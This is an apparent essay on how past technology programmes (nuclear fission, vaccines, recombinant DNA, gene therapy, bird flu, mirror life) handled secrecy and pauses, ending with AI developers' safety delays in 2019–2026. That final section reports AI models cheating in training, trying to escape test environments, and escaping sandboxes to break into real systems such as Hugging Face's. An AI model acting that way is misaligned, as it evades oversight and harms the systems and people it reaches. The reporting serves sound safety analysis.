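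Szilard had more success in keeping research secret in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied.

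German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Historians such as Mark Walker are more doubtful. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realised in 1941 that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad result, but army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have needed a huge industrial effort to make a bomb.

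Secrecy also kept the measurement from friendly scientists in Britain. French physicists who had escaped there were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead.

American physicists didn't widely adopt secrecy until the summer of 1940. In June, two researchers at Berkeley published a step toward making plutonium, without realizing that it could be used in bombs. After protests from as far away as Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones, and he told authors that he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

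A careful developer can therefore expect to gain more by withholding a result that others would struggle to reproduce than one that a rival is about to reach. If a rival is close, the developer needs the rival's agreement to withhold the result too, and has to ask early and convincingly. The letters show clearly why the 1939 plan failed, but the effect of secrecy in 1940 is much less certain, because it depends on what German physicists would have done with the withheld number.

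### The Manhattan Project and a rival that had given up

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race with Germany. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German scientists had helped discover fission and the German army was paying for uranium research. But in the summer of 1942, just as the American project was getting under way, German officials decided against a full-scale effort because they didn't expect a bomb in time to affect the war.

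The Allies took more than two years to find out that Germany had stopped racing to build a bomb. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that followed the advancing armies, seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. German physicists had still not achieved a chain reaction, which Fermi's group had done in Chicago in December 1942, so they were at least two years behind.

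Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the work on the atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biography, he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

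Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. According to Rotblat, the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project were content to let other people decide how to use their work. This is one man's account, written forty years later, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with colleagues before he left.

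By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and had purposes besides deterring Germany. It continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested a bomb on July 16. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with another on August 6.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over 49 months after the first American test. It copied the American plutonium bomb of 1945 with the help of spies such as Klaus Fuchs, so a good part of its progress came from diffusion. Because the design dated from 1945, the Soviet Union would probably have needed about as long even if American weapons research had stopped that year. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same two-stage type three years later.

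American officials disagreed widely about how long the lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, predicted in 1944 that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought it might take twenty. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

The Americans overestimated Germany, which had given up on building a bomb, and later underestimated the Soviet Union, which was catching up fast. A developer that hurries for fear of a rival should keep checking how close the rival is, and should decide in advance what it will do if the rival turns out to be far behind. By the time the Alsos mission established that Germany was far behind, the people in charge of the American project had found other reasons to finish the bomb.

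None of this proves that starting the race was a mistake. In 1942 even a small chance of a German bomb could justify great haste. The war was also an unusual setting, because the rival's work was hidden, delay could lead to many deaths, and the government had an immediate use for the weapon. The evidence about stopping is stronger. If only one scientist left a staff that included many who had joined because of Germany, a developer shouldn't assume that its employees will slow a project down when its original justification disappears.

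### The fire at Windscale

In 1946 the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain, and the British government set out to make its own plutonium for bombs. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, describes the two reactors, or piles, that the government built on the coast of north-west England. They started up in 1950 and 1951. The designers chose air cooling for safety, because a water-cooled reactor that lost its water might have required evacuating more land than Britain could spare. The air cooled the graphite cores and then left through chimneys nearly 400 feet high.

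The physicist John Cockcroft pointed out that if the uranium caught fire, radioactive material would go up the chimneys. He recommended filters, but those running the project ignored him until late in construction, so builders had to fit the filters, which engineers called "Cockcroft's follies", to the tops of the finished chimneys.

The hurry continued after the piles opened. By 1957 the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban tests, and the piles were making tritium for it, which their designers had not planned for. The operators also had to let the core heat up from time to time to release energy that neutrons had gradually stored in the graphite. They monitored the heating with temperature sensors that engineers had positioned for normal running.

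During one of these releases, which began on October 7, 1957, part of Pile No. 1 overheated. A second heating the next morning seemed to work, but on October 10 the temperature was rising again. The operators turned on the fans to cool the core, which fed a fire they didn't yet know about. It had probably been burning for two days. They tried to blow it out with more air, then tried carbon dioxide, then water, which could have caused a hydrogen explosion. The fire went out only after they shut off the fans.

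Hampshire credits the filters with preventing a far worse disaster, while Nuclear Engineering International emphasises that they failed to stop two large releases. Both can be right, because filters catch particles more easily than vapours such as iodine. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, give the release of radioactive iodine as 1,800 terabecquerels. The pile's instruments recorded little of use, so Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, estimated the emissions from the weather and contamination on the ground. They consider the figures for the main substances accurate to within a factor of about two.

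Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, and children take it in through milk. Officials banned milk from the worst-affected area for about six weeks and poured some three million litres down drains. They aimed to keep every child's thyroid dose below 200 milligray. The highest measured dose was 160, though some untested children may have received up to 360. Earlier researchers cited by McNally and colleagues estimated that a fully effective ban would halve the total thyroid dose in the county and leave about eight extra cases of thyroid cancer there, which implies about sixteen without the ban.

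McNally and colleagues then looked for these cancers among people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated areas. They found five cases from 1981 to 2020, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county. This rules out a large increase but not a small one, since the statistical margin allows about four extra cases and any that appeared before 1981 are missing. ARPANSA (2024), the Australian radiation regulator, suggests that the milk ban may have prevented an increase. The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* reports an estimate of up to 240 extra deaths from all cancers across a much wider area. Researchers calculated that number from radiation doses, not from recorded deaths.

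The fire is an example of state hazard. It broke out in the pile's seventh year, and the earlier years without a disaster had not made the pile safe, because energy was building up in the graphite the whole time. Cockcroft's filters also show that someone who can't slow a dangerous project may still be able to speed up the protection around it. The filters would have been easier to add before the chimneys were built.

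It's harder to say how much the hurry contributed, because a slower British programme might have built the same air-cooled piles with the same poor understanding of graphite. The filters are also a biased example, because people are more likely to remember a mocked precaution that turned out to matter than one that was never needed.

### How light water became the standard reactor

Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry away heat and slow neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water dominates the market largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily, even though people consider it inferior to other technologies.

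The US Navy gave light-water reactors their early start. It wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The American government also wanted a civilian power station soon, before the Soviet Union and Britain could win the prestige and the foreign customers, and light water was the design closest to being ready. The first large civilian plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a reactor derived from the naval programme. The United States later subsidised light-water reactors in western Europe.

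Economists call the result lock-in. Suppose the first plant of design A costs 100, the first plant of design B costs 90, and each design's cost falls by 10 percent whenever the number built doubles. If a navy has already paid for eight plants of design A, the next costs about 73. A buyer will choose it over the first plant of design B, although B would cost only 66 after eight plants. Each new order for A widens A's cost advantage.

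Later light-water plants in the United States cost more than earlier ones, which fits this mechanism poorly. Early adoption may have mattered more because it made the design familiar to manufacturers, buyers and regulators.

There is also a good case that light water won on merit. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) lists the experimental reactors that the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear research, built or supported, including ones cooled by liquid sodium, helium, heavy water and organic liquids. In these trials and in the demonstration plants that followed, light water was the most economical and reliable. The Fermi fast reactor near Detroit, for example, had so many technical and safety problems that it never entered commercial operation. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, a blogger's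 review written after three more decades of operating experience, finds that much of the early optimism about light water was technically justified.

The trials did not compare the designs on equal terms, though, because the Navy had put money and engineers into light water. *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development* adds that sodium-cooled and helium-cooled reactors had successful demonstrations. The Navy's support may have led to the early choice of a good design, but nobody can say whether another would have become better with the same investment.

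The speed of the orders did more obvious harm than the choice of design. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon did the same. Both lost heavily on these sales, but buyers took the low prices as proof that nuclear power was cheap. The economic historians Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in the Texas Observer (1979), called what followed a "Great Bandwagon Market".

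| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1963 | A utility orders the first full-scale plant with private finance, at a fixed price |
| Mid-1966 | The two manufacturers stop offering fixed prices, after about 14 plants |
| Next 18 months | Utilities order 44 more plants without a fixed price |
| 1968–1969 | The first full-scale commercial plants are finished; orders have already reached 70 gigawatts |
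| 1975 | New orders almost cease |
| 1979 | A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melts down |

Utilities committed to seventy gigawatts of nuclear capacity, equivalent to almost 90 reactors of 800 megawatts each, before anyone had run a full-scale commercial plant. About half of the utilities that invested in nuclear power bought only one reactor, so they had no earlier reactor of their own to learn from.

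Reactors also grew quickly. In 1963 the largest American power reactors produced less than 300 megawatts, but utilities were soon ordering units of more than 1,000. Buyers expected bigger reactors to cost less per unit of power. Government analysts later found that they would have if construction had taken no longer. In practice, construction took so much longer that they cost more. Plants finished after 1975 took more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those finished after 1985 cost more than three times as much as their predecessors.

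Gillespie and colleagues can't separate the causes of these increases. Designs became more complicated, many buyers were inexperienced, and regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction. Those changes resulted partly from the hurry. A major government study of reactor accidents did not appear until 1975, when the ordering was over. Hampshire notes that it found much of the risk came from seemingly minor events, such as small leaks and human error, rather than the large accidents that designers had prepared for. Four years later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The new safety rules that followed applied to both finished and unfinished reactors.

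The manufacturers also carried only part of the risk. Before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, General Electric and Westinghouse said they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without protection from liability. The act capped what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. This got the industry started, but it left people outside the industry to bear much of the possible damage, so companies had less reason to wait for better evidence about safety.

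One careful manufacturer could have done little about the bandwagon. If it had quoted realistic prices and asked customers to wait for operating results, they could have bought from its competitor. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a better position because it licensed every plant. It could have approved a few plants of one size and watched them run before allowing more, but its job was also to promote nuclear power. A careful developer acting alone could still get a safer design ready before buyers committed. This matters because an early choice can last for decades. It is a reason to develop the safer design quickly, but not to speed up the technology as a whole.

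The cost figures are weak evidence about the effects of haste in general. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to 3 percent and borrowing became more expensive, which would have hurt the industry even if it had built more slowly. France also built light-water reactors quickly, but in standard series for a single national utility, and its costs rose far less. Rapid building seems to have done the most damage where dozens of inexperienced buyers each ordered a slightly different plant before the first plants had operated.

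## Timing in the history of vaccines and genetic engineering

In 1955, American drug companies began supplying a new polio vaccine almost as soon as a trial showed it worked. One company's vaccine gave people polio, and the whole country stopped vaccinating for a time. Twenty years later, genetic engineers paused some of their experiments before any accident happened.

### The Cutter vaccine

Jonas Salk's vaccine contained killed poliovirus, which trains the immune system without causing disease. On April 12, 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced the trial's result, and the government licensed the vaccine within hours, as *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’* recounts. Six companies had approval to make it. According to DocsTeach, an educational site of the US National Archives, reports of polio linked to the vaccine were circulating by April 25. Investigators traced most of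 the bad doses to Cutter Laboratories in California, which recalled its vaccine on April 27.

About 120,000 of Cutter's doses contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* estimates that they exposed at least 220,000 people, including relatives of the vaccinated children. The virus severely paralysed 164 people and killed 10. Idaho usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June. In 1955 it had 88, and the vaccine accounted for 84 of them.

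Cutter had followed the available guidelines and released only batches that passed the required tests. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book by the vaccine scientist Paul Offit, lists several causes. The manufacturers didn't fully understand how to kill the virus, one of the three strains was extremely virulent, and a seemingly trivial switch to glass filters had enormous consequences. The tests were also poor at detecting small amounts of live virus. If one dose in 100 is dangerous and a company tests 50, it will find nothing wrong about 60 percent of the time.

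A few more days of review might not have caught the problem with Cutter's polio vaccine, but a slower start would have limited the damage. Paralysis began four to ten days after the injection, and about 400,000 people received the vaccine within ten days, most of them before doctors could see a problem. If Cutter had vaccinated a tenth as many people and then waited two weeks, the same rate of harm would have meant about 16 cases of severe paralysis. A long delay would also have done harm, because polio was most common in summer.

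The accident also hurt the companies that had made safe vaccine. Roos, writing for the History channel, says it damaged the reputation of Salk's vaccine and helped Albert Sabin's rival vaccine. A jury found Cutter liable, though not negligent, because it had implicitly promised a safe product. Offit argues that this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry, and Treanor credits a federal compensation programme with keeping manufacturers in business. The accident also led to effective federal regulation of vaccines, according to an online history also called *The Cutter Incident*.

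A careful company can do little to prevent such a setback by improving only its own product. Suppose each of six companies has a 5 percent chance of releasing a bad batch, and one bad batch stops everyone's sales. The chance of a stoppage is 26 percent. If one company eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to 23 percent, but if all six halve theirs, it falls to 14 percent. Even a selfish company therefore has a reason to share safety methods with its competitors and support strict common standards.

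### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning experiments with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the virus's DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* work.

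A phone call was enough while only one laboratory had such a plan. By 1973, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed a much easier method of joining DNA, which many laboratories could use. Berg and a small group of colleagues responded in July 1974 with a public letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and Cohen signed the letter too, although they had a strong interest in continuing.

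In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California, and on the last morning they voted to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them James Watson, who had helped call for the pause. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, immediately adopted the statement as interim rules, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

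The guidelines matched precautions to the estimated danger. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on the way out (P4). For some experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The pause produced some new safety work. At Asilomar, the biologist Sydney Brenner had championed the use of weakened bacteria, and one group of scientists had worked on designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

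The pause produced much less knowledge about the danger itself. As Fredrickson points out, scientists could answer many of their questions only by doing the experiments they considered hazardous. They learned more once they resumed under strict conditions, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments have since caused no documented harm to public health. In hindsight, the pause probably prevented no disaster, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1974.

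The pause also did little to hold back research. Fredrickson puts its length at six months, while Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, puts it at two years, roughly the time until the full guidelines appeared. During the pause, scientists made great progress in reading DNA sequences and building genes from chemicals, so they could work faster when they resumed.

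### Why scientists kept to it

Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violation of the voluntary pause. Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement among physicists in 1939, when one of the two leading laboratories refused. Berg had several advantages. The leading scientists in a small field made the request jointly and publicly, and many of their colleagues were worried about infecting themselves or others. They also knew that they could lose public trust if someone broke the pause. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its funding.

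Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds a similar pattern in six historical cases. Self-restraint was more likely in small fields with an obvious risk, especially if journals or other gatekeepers supported it and the government seemed ready to step in. The sample is small, and such cases are rare.

The request was also modest, since it covered only some experiments and was to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the later rules more often if those had been more burdensome or scientifically dubious. He counts two breaches, both after the rewards had grown. One was an accident during the race for insulin. In the other, Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He lost several grants and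 resigned as head of his department, and his colleagues remembered the penalty for years.

Berg doubts that a conference like Asilomar would settle today's disputes about biology, because more money is at stake and the moral disagreements are deeper. In 1974 no company had a product that depended on the experiments.

### The race for human insulin

People with diabetes then used insulin from pigs and cattle. In the late 1970s, three groups tried to make bacteria produce human insulin: Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman's at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Genentech, a new company that Boyer had founded with the investor Robert Swanson. Eli Lilly, the main American insulin producer, had contracts with competing groups, according to Genentech. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported concerns that scientists in such a hurry might be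 taking shortcuts.

Early in 1977, Axel Ullrich of the UCSF group broke a rule by copying the rat insulin gene with a carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the agency's director had not yet certified. Ullrich had apparently misunderstood the difference, though he knew about the problem by February 4, almost a month before he confirmed his success. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with another carrier after it was certified on April 18. His superiors announced the result on May 23 without mentioning the breach. Obeying the rule from the start would have delayed the group by a few months at most. The rule did not improve safety in this case, because the permitted carrier was the less safe of the two.

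Gilbert's group at Harvard faced greater obstacles. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research and lifted it only in early 1977. The group got bacteria to make rat insulin in 1978, but working with natural human genes required P4 containment, which few places except military laboratories had. Gilbert and three colleagues got a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. They had accidentally contaminated their material while preparing for the trip, and by the time they discovered this, after much work, they had no time to start again. Ullrich went to a Lilly laboratory in France to work with human genes, and contamination spoiled his material too.

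Genentech's partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles built the insulin gene from chemicals. The NIH rules did not cover copying synthetic genes, so Genentech could work in a leased warehouse. On August 24, 1978, its team got bacteria to make human insulin. Lilly soon signed an agreement with Genentech and began selling the insulin in 1983. By 1995 it accounted for more than 60 percent of American insulin sales.

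The rules were only part of the reason the restrained scientists lost. The contamination was bad luck, although a group working in its own laboratory could have recovered from it more easily. Gilbert's laboratory also had many other projects, while Genentech's future depended on a few. Stern thinks that, without the contamination, Harvard might have produced human insulin at about the same time as Genentech, but would still have been much further from a product it could sell.

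Genentech won without being reckless. The exemption for synthetic genes had some logic, because a synthetic gene contains only the sequence that chemists put into it, whereas material taken from human cells might include something unexpected. The rules slowed only the potentially more dangerous method. A safety-focused developer can sometimes keep its place in a race in the same way, by finding a safer route early. Regulators should expect competitors to move to whatever method the rules leave unrestricted, and should check that it is safer.

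### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who had just turned 18, joined an early trial of a treatment for an inherited liver disorder. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that diet and drugs controlled his mild form of the disease, and that he volunteered mainly to help others. The virus that carried the gene triggered a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later. Researchers considered such viruses reasonably safe at the time, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, but two monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests.

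Regulators responded with closer oversight and stricter requirements for trials. *Small populations, big impact* calls the death a turning point for the field and says it led researchers to design and monitor trials better. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* says that the death and several later cases of leukaemia practically halted gene therapy development for years. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012.

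The 13 years between Gelsinger's death and that approval are a poor measure of how much his trial harmed the field. The leukaemia cases, in children treated for a severe immune disorder, involved a different kind of virus and would have caused alarm anyway. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* also finds little progress since the first trial in 1990, so the technology was struggling before 1999. The delay with the clearest dates was much shorter. In January 2003, after the second leukaemia case, American regulators stopped all trials that used the same kind of virus in blood stem cells, and they eased the ban in April.

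Still, as with Cutter, an accident in one project slowed others that had no part in it. A developer that hurries to stay ahead of a careless rival may cause such an accident itself, and patients would then wait longer for a sound treatment.

### Bird flu and the unilateralist's curse

In late 2011, a dispute broke out over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each made versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets, to learn whether it might cause a human pandemic. A US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without details that could help someone misuse the work. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and both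 journals had published by the end of June.

People who all wanted to prevent a pandemic disagreed about whether publication would help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

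Suppose five groups have the same dangerous result, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the group that releases the result is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

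If one of the five groups decides never to release the result, the chance of a release falls only from 41 to 34 percent. But the group's restraint matters more if it would otherwise have released the result by mistake. In that case, holding back keeps the result secret 66 percent of the time, because it fails only if another group makes the same mistake. With 20 groups, that would fall to 14 percent.

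A group that thinks release is safe should also ask why nobody else has released the result. Suppose the result is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each group judges correctly 90 percent of the time in either case. If one other group disagrees, the odds are even again. If four other groups all disagree, the odds are 729 to 1 that the result is dangerous. Real groups read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so four similar opinions are weaker evidence than these odds suggest. A group that has published nothing may also not have the result yet.

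Groups do much better if they decide together. If they release the result only when at least three of the five think it is safe, the chance of releasing a dangerous one falls from 41 percent to under 1 percent, and they still release a safe one 99 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would be too cautious, with a 41 percent chance of withholding a safe and useful result. A group that holds back alone should try to bring the others into a joint decision, or persuade a journal or funder to apply one decision to all of them. It may have to do this without revealing the details, since the result can leak through conversation as well as through a paper.

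*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people often invoke the curse to stop others from acting, even though acting without permission usually does more good than harm. The objection is fair for warnings, since Pollack didn't need anyone's consent to telephone Berg, and Berg could have ignored him. It is weaker for publishing a dangerous result, because nobody can take the information back.

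### A warning about mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Natural DNA is right-handed, while the amino acids in natural proteins are left-handed (Stanford University, 2024). A mirror organism would reverse both. No one has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that no one should (Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid, 2024). They fear that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and then spread unchecked.

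Two of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, estimate that scientists could build such bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Some signatories had spent years working towards that goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, stopped her research on mirror cells, ZME Science reports. She said there was still time for a conversation.

Because mirror-organism research is at an early stage, scientists give up much less by holding back than they would have in the insulin race. No company has a mirror organism to sell and no laboratory is close to making one, so a scientist who stops loses a research programme but not a lead of a few months. Researchers can also turn to safer work, such as individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

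But the signatories are asking for restraint that may have to last for decades, whereas scientists at Asilomar needed to hold back only until they had agreed on rules. Meanwhile, other research could make mirror bacteria easier to build, so more groups could build them despite the warning. Nobody can test the danger directly without creating the organism, so a future group might also decide that the fears were exaggerated, as fears about recombinant DNA were.

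Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. In February 2026, Ireland (2026) was still asking in *Danger in the mirror* what people were doing to prevent a catastrophe. Deciding how early to stop is difficult. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could help chemists produce useful mirror molecules, but it would also bring a mirror organism closer. If scientists wait to set a limit until someone has built most of the parts, many laboratories may be able to take the last step, and only one would have to take it.

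## What AI developers have done

On several occasions since 2019, AI companies have delayed releasing or training a model, citing safety. Most of these delays lasted between two weeks and a year. It's usually clear what the company delayed, but much harder to tell whether rivals sped up or slowed down in response.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent articles, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

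OpenAI had described its method publicly, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full GPT-2 model that they had trained themselves with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In the same month, Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI had therefore kept the full model from others for about six months, and no rival visibly slowed down. The caution was probably unnecessary for GPT-2, but OpenAI gave up little by releasing it in stages to find out.

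Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google and Microsoft announced chatbots the following February. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

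Anthropic held Claude back for about a year, but this delayed the rush to release chatbots by at most about half a year, because OpenAI started it anyway. Even that delay is uncertain, because few people had heard of Anthropic in 2022 and an early Claude might have attracted much less attention than ChatGPT did.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. About two months later, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 has filters that block work such as writing malware, but some partners can use a related model, Claude Mythos 5, without those filters.

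Two months is a short time, but defenders probably had it largely to themselves, because the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity that summer.

OpenAI later took a similar precaution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but it also could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Companies whose models become dangerous at about the same time may adopt the same precaution independently.

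Anthropic also delayed some of its internal work that spring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, because the model had begun to cheat. In April the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features.

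Anthropic suspects that its work on the training tasks prevented worse behaviour later. To test the effect of faulty tasks, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems, and it misbehaved more than any public model they tested. The experiment shows that bad training tasks can make a model dangerous, but not how much danger the month's freeze removed, because the researchers trained the model on far more faulty tasks than ordinary training would contain.

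Rivals may not have known about these internal delays at the time, so the delays could hardly have influenced them. But a developer can benefit from this kind of delay even if no rival delays too.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into some of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Several pauses followed.

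| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests |
| August 14 | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a pause in some of its work on new models |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses that it had paused some tests and some reinforcement learning |
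| September 19–20 | An OpenAI model gets onto the internet from inside a sandbox, and OpenAI pauses training again |
| By October 24 | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models |

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) links it to the Hugging Face break-in, while Axios emphasises the danger from Astra, which had no part in the break-in. OpenAI introduced a system that alerts staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and stops the model if they can't resolve the problem in that time. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that by late September the company was improving its security again because the first upgrades weren't enough. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the second pause ended in October, about a month after it began.

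Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks while it built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape. By the end of August it had restarted most of the training.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably paused when they did because both had just discovered that their models could attack real systems, not because one was copying the other. Anthropic's pause must have begun by about mid-August to last several weeks, so it probably started before OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI announced its pause two weeks before Anthropic disclosed one.

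Anthropic writes that OpenAI's report of the break-in prompted its own July investigation, which led to the disclosure of the three incidents. Anthropic also used details from OpenAI to build some of the simulations for its experiment on cheating. OpenAI's influence on Anthropic is the clearest effect on a rival in any of these cases, and it came from disclosing a failure rather than from slowing down.

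### The employees' letter and the White House accord

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that summer called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

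Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the August pauses. That is possible, but the incidents that alarmed the employees also gave managers their own reason to pause. Employees may have more influence by threatening to leave. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. Several people in senior safety roles had recently left, though Axios does not give their reasons.

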